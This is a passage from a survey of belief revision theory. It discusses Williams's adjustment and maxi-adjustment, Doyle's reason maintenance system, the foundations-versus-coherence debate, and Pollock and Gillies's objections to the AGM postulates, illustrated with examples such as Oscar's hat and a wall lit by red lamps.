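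Suppose the ranked agent learns ¬r with firmness 2. It must give up r, which has rank 1, but it keeps the other two sentences because they rank higher. The new list is h → r at 3, r → h at 2 and ¬r at 2. From h → r and ¬r it follows that Oscar is bareheaded (¬h). If the agent then learns h with firmness 1, it must give up ¬h, which has rank 2. It drops ¬r and keeps the two conditionals, and since h and h → r imply r, it concludes that it is raining.

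Adjustment is therefore a finite calculus, and each revision satisfies all eight postulates. Like every method of revision, it requires tests of logical consequence.

But it can violate the Darwiche–Pearl postulates. Suppose the agent learns ¬r with firmness 2 and then learns r instead of h. Learning ¬r leaves both ¬r and r → h at rank 2, so the agent loses both when it learns r. The agent then believes that it is raining but has no opinion about the hat. Had it learned only r, it would still have believed that Oscar was wearing his hat. This violates DP2, which requires the same beliefs in both cases because r contradicts the earlier news.

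Maxi-adjustment, Williams's second rule, treats sentences as independent unless the list connects them. To give up p, the agent works down the list level by level, starting from the rank of p. It removes a sentence only if the sentence follows from p or belongs to a minimal group on its level that, together with the sentences kept from higher levels, implies p. If r has rank 2 and h has rank 1, an agent that learns ¬r now removes r and keeps h, because h does not help to imply r.

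*Applying Maxi-adjustment to Adaptive Information Filtering Agents*, by Lau, ter Hofstede and Bruza, uses this rule in a program that selects web pages for a user. The program ranks its beliefs about which keywords interest the user by how often those keywords appear in pages the user has accepted or rejected. In one example, it believes with rank 0.785 that the user does not want pages about sculpture. The user then rejects several pages about art, which gives "not art" a rank of 0.856. Since the program also believes that sculpture is art, it raises "not sculpture" to 0.856 without asking for more feedback. The ranks come from evidence about the user, so they can be used to explain why the program keeps one belief and drops another.

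Lau and colleagues report that revision by maxi-adjustment is an AGM revision, and that contraction satisfies every postulate except recovery. This is true of the basic postulates, but when several sentences share a rank, revision can violate subexpansion and contraction can violate conjunctive inclusion. When the three sentences about the composers share a rank, maxi-adjustment gives the same answers as Nebel's unranked method. If every sentence has its own rank, the agent keeps the same sentences as under Nebel's ranked method, and its revisions satisfy all eight postulates.

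In *SATEN*, Williams and Sims describe a program that runs in a web browser and performs AGM revisions on a ranking the user supplies.

### Recording reasons

Doyle's reason maintenance system of 1979 stores no ranks. It stores beliefs, which it treats as mere labels, and reasons. Each reason has a conclusion, a list of beliefs that must be present and a list of beliefs that must be absent. For example:

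| Conclusion | Beliefs that must be present | Beliefs that must be absent |
|---|---|---|
| It rains | None | None |
| Oscar wears his hat | It rains | Oscar left his hat on the train yesterday |

A reason without conditions makes its conclusion a premise. The program accepts a belief exactly when a non-circular chain of reasons leads to it from premises or from the absence of other beliefs. Given the table, it accepts that it rains and that Oscar wears his hat. If someone deletes the reason for "it rains", the program drops both beliefs. But if someone has also recorded that a neighbour saw Oscar in his hat, and that this is a reason to believe he is wearing it, the program keeps the belief about the hat.

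A set of reasons may support no acceptable set of beliefs, or several. Suppose the program is to believe that Nixon is a pacifist unless it believes that he is not, and to believe that he is not a pacifist unless it believes that he is. Either belief is then acceptable on its own. When the reasons change and several sets are acceptable, the program tries to choose one close to its previous beliefs, but it may not choose the closest because finding that set takes too long.

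Adding a premise corresponds to expansion, and deleting all the reasons for a belief corresponds to contraction. Revision needs another procedure, dependency-directed backtracking. The user tells the program which label stands for a contradiction. If the program marks that label as believed, it follows the reasons back to an assumption, which is a belief that depends on the absence of another, and defeats it. If the contradiction follows only from premises and reasons without exceptions, the program leaves the contradiction in place.

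The program satisfies few of the AGM postulates. Closure, extensionality and consistency can all fail because it applies no logic beyond the recorded reasons. Exceptions cause further violations. The belief that Oscar left his hat on the train is compatible with the belief that he is wearing it, since he may have got it back, but adding the first belief makes the program drop the second, contrary to vacuity. When the program gives up the first belief, it adds the second, contrary to inclusion. Recovery holds if no reason has exceptions, because making the deleted belief a premise restores everything that depended on it.

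Even so, recorded reasons handle the example of Cleopatra's children well. The reader's beliefs that Cleopatra had a son and that she had a daughter depend on the premise that the book is reliable. Deleting that premise removes both, as well as the belief that she had a child. When the reader later adds "Cleopatra had a child" on better authority, the other two beliefs do not return.

### Are reasons worth keeping?

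Philosophers distinguish two views of justified belief. On the foundations theory, an agent should hold a belief only if there is a satisfactory reason for it. On the coherence theory, the origin of a belief does not matter, and the agent may keep it as long as it fits with the agent's other beliefs. Most writers have treated reason maintenance as an example of the foundations theory and the AGM theory as an example of the coherence theory.

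Gärdenfors (1992), in *The dynamics of belief systems*, compares foundations and coherence theories and favours coherence, though he acknowledges that people sometimes give up beliefs because their reasons turn out to be invalid, as when a measuring instrument is faulty. As Doyle reports his argument, keeping track of where beliefs came from is extremely demanding and brings little benefit, because people rarely have to withdraw a justification. Experiments also show that people seldom remember their reasons and often keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was worthless.

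Doyle replies that a program need not imitate human memory to be useful. He also finds it odd to criticise the foundations theory both for being unlike people and for being inefficient, since people may not reason in the most efficient way.

Doyle notes that Gärdenfors never compares the computing time needed to revise beliefs with reasons and with an entrenchment ordering. If no reason has exceptions, the time to update the beliefs from their reasons grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs involved. With exceptions, it can grow exponentially. An entrenchment ordering stored as ranked dual atoms is exponentially long, and the agent also has to update it. Doyle argues more generally that if the ordering contains all the information in the reasons, then translating the reasons into an ordering and revising with it is one way of revising with reasons. Revising with the ordering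 can therefore be faster than the best method of revising with reasons by at most the time the translation takes.

This answers the objection that reasons are uneconomical, but does not show that they are always more economical than an ordering. The exponential figure depends on storing dual atoms, and Williams's lists can be much shorter. The general argument applies only if the ordering contains the reasons.

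Gärdenfors believed that it often does, and illustrated this with Oscar's hat. Suppose an agent that believes r, h and r → h gives up r. By the contraction rule, the agent keeps h exactly when r ∨ h is more entrenched than r. Since r is equivalent to (r ∨ h) ∧ (r ∨ ¬h), it is as entrenched as the less entrenched of these two disjunctions. So the agent keeps h exactly when r ∨ h is more entrenched than r ∨ ¬h.

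The second disjunction is equivalent to h → r, "if Oscar wears his hat, it rains". An agent that thinks rain is Oscar's only reason for wearing a hat holds h → r more firmly than r ∨ h, and loses h. An agent that thinks he wears it in any weather ranks the two the other way round and keeps h. The ordering thus shows whether the belief about the hat depends on the belief about the rain, even without a recorded reason.

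Spohn's definition of a reason generalises this. In terms of entrenchment, p is a reason for q if the agent believes both and p ∨ q is no more entrenched than p, so that giving up p means losing q. The definition has several faults:

- **It allows circles.** In the ranked example r, h and r ∨ h all have rank 1, so the rain is a reason for the hat and the hat is a reason for the rain. Gärdenfors himself noticed that such circles can arise.
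- **It overlooks beliefs with more than one reason.** Suppose an agent thinks the hat has nothing to do with the weather, and holds r and h equally firmly and r ∨ h more firmly. Either r or h is enough to support r ∨ h, but giving up one of them leaves the other, so neither counts as a reason.
- **It covers only current beliefs.** Doyle's program can store "rain is a reason to expect the hat" while believing neither. Entrenchment puts every sentence the agent does not believe at the bottom, so it cannot record such a reason in this way.

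Gärdenfors hoped for a better definition. Doyle doubts that comparing two beliefs and their logical combinations can ever be enough, because a second reason for a belief can change the ordering in complicated ways.

Circles are less of a problem for recorded reasons. A user may record rain as a reason to expect the hat and the hat as a reason to expect rain. Someone who sees either one can then infer the other. If neither observation remains, the program drops both beliefs instead of letting them support each other.

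Doyle also tries the opposite translation, from reasons to an ordering, in which p ≤ q if deleting all the reasons for q also removes p. This ordering is not complete. If p and q are both premises, deleting one leaves the other, so neither p ≤ q nor q ≤ p holds. Doyle describes two such beliefs as equally entrenched, but by his definition they are incomparable, as Sven Ove Hansson would expect of unrelated beliefs.

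Del Val (1994), in *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision*, proved the two theories equivalent, a mathematical question that neither side had settled. The result undermines the claim that one theory can represent changes of belief that the other cannot. But the practical dispute remains open, because one description may be much longer than the other, or much harder for a person to supply. Doyle argues for reasons partly on these practical grounds. When a program draws a new inference, recording one reason is simpler than working out how the whole ordering should change.

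It is also doubtful that belief sets correspond to coherentism and belief bases to foundationalism. *Providing foundations for coherentism* (1999) proves that four theses commonly associated with coherentism are incompatible with representing beliefs as a logically closed set. Someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France also believes "Paris or Rome is the capital of France", but hardly any coherentist would count the second belief as support for the first. On this view, the relevant coherence is among beliefs that the agent has not merely derived from others, and identifying those beliefs requires something like a belief base. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also warns against equating the two distinctions.

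### Should a theory start from postulates at all?

In *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, the philosophers John Pollock and Anthony Gillies reject the whole approach for two reasons. They argue that the postulates mention only beliefs and the logical relations between them, which is too little to determine how beliefs should change. They also argue that postulates are unnecessary if we have a detailed theory of reasoning, because we can apply that theory directly. The theory they have in mind is the one behind Pollock's program OSCAR.

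In OSCAR, reasoning begins with perception. If a wall looks red, that is a reason to believe that it is red, but further information can defeat this inference in two ways. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the wall is not red. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the wall's look indicates its colour. For example, if we learn that red lamps light the wall, its look is no longer evidence that it is red. This is not a reason to think that it is another colour, since red walls also look red in red light.

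Undercutting defeaters seem to refute the vacuity postulate, which says that an agent who learns something compatible with its beliefs should keep them all. Suppose someone believes a wall is red only because it looks red, and then learns that red lamps are lighting it. The wall could still be red, so an AGM agent must keep the belief, but the person should give it up.

Pollock and Gillies also argue that K * p is not well defined. An agent needs an argument for p before it can add p to its justified beliefs, and different arguments may support or defeat different further beliefs. Two agents with the same beliefs may also hold them with different degrees of justification, so the same argument for p may convince one but not the other.

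A conclusion that the agent does not believe can still affect what else it should believe. Suppose Smith and Jones, whom it trusts equally, each say that the other is a liar. The agent should believe neither accusation. If Smith then says that it is raining, the agent should not believe him, because Jones's accusation is unresolved and still gives it reason to doubt Smith.

Much of this is an objection to belief sets rather than to the postulates. Friedman and Halpern had already argued that revision should apply to an epistemic state, and a ranking can represent differences in how firmly two agents hold the same beliefs. If the agent treats "Smith said that it is raining" as the input, it can use its opinion of Smith to decide whether it is raining. After the mutual accusations, it believes that Smith or Jones is unreliable but not which, so it leaves open whether it is raining.

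The red-lamp case is harder to accommodate, but it can be answered by considering whether the agent believed that the lighting was normal. If it did, the news about the lamps contradicts its beliefs, so vacuity does not apply, and a ranking on which red and white walls are equally plausible under red lamps makes it suspend judgement. If instead it believed that the wall was red while leaving the lighting open, it committed itself to "even if the lamps are red, the wall is red", and so should keep its belief.

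This reply preserves the vacuity postulate by giving the agent many more beliefs. The agent must already have ruled out red lamps, tinted glasses, hallucinations and anything else that would undercut its evidence, and ranked all these possibilities. This may be acceptable as a description of the agent's commitments, but a program cannot store an endless list. OSCAR needs to consider a defeater only when an argument for it turns up, and Doyle's program likewise assumes there are no exceptions until it has a reason to believe in one.

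The objection that postulates are unnecessary is weaker, because general conditions help us judge whether the beliefs a detailed theory assigns to an agent are sensible. Nebel, for example, used the postulates to find where existing database methods went wrong and which ranking would correct them. Pollock and Gillies themselves prove a general condition from their theory, that an agent keeps all its beliefs if a new argument produces no new defeaters for its conclusions. This is the vacuity postulate with "produces no new defeaters" in place of "is compatible with K".
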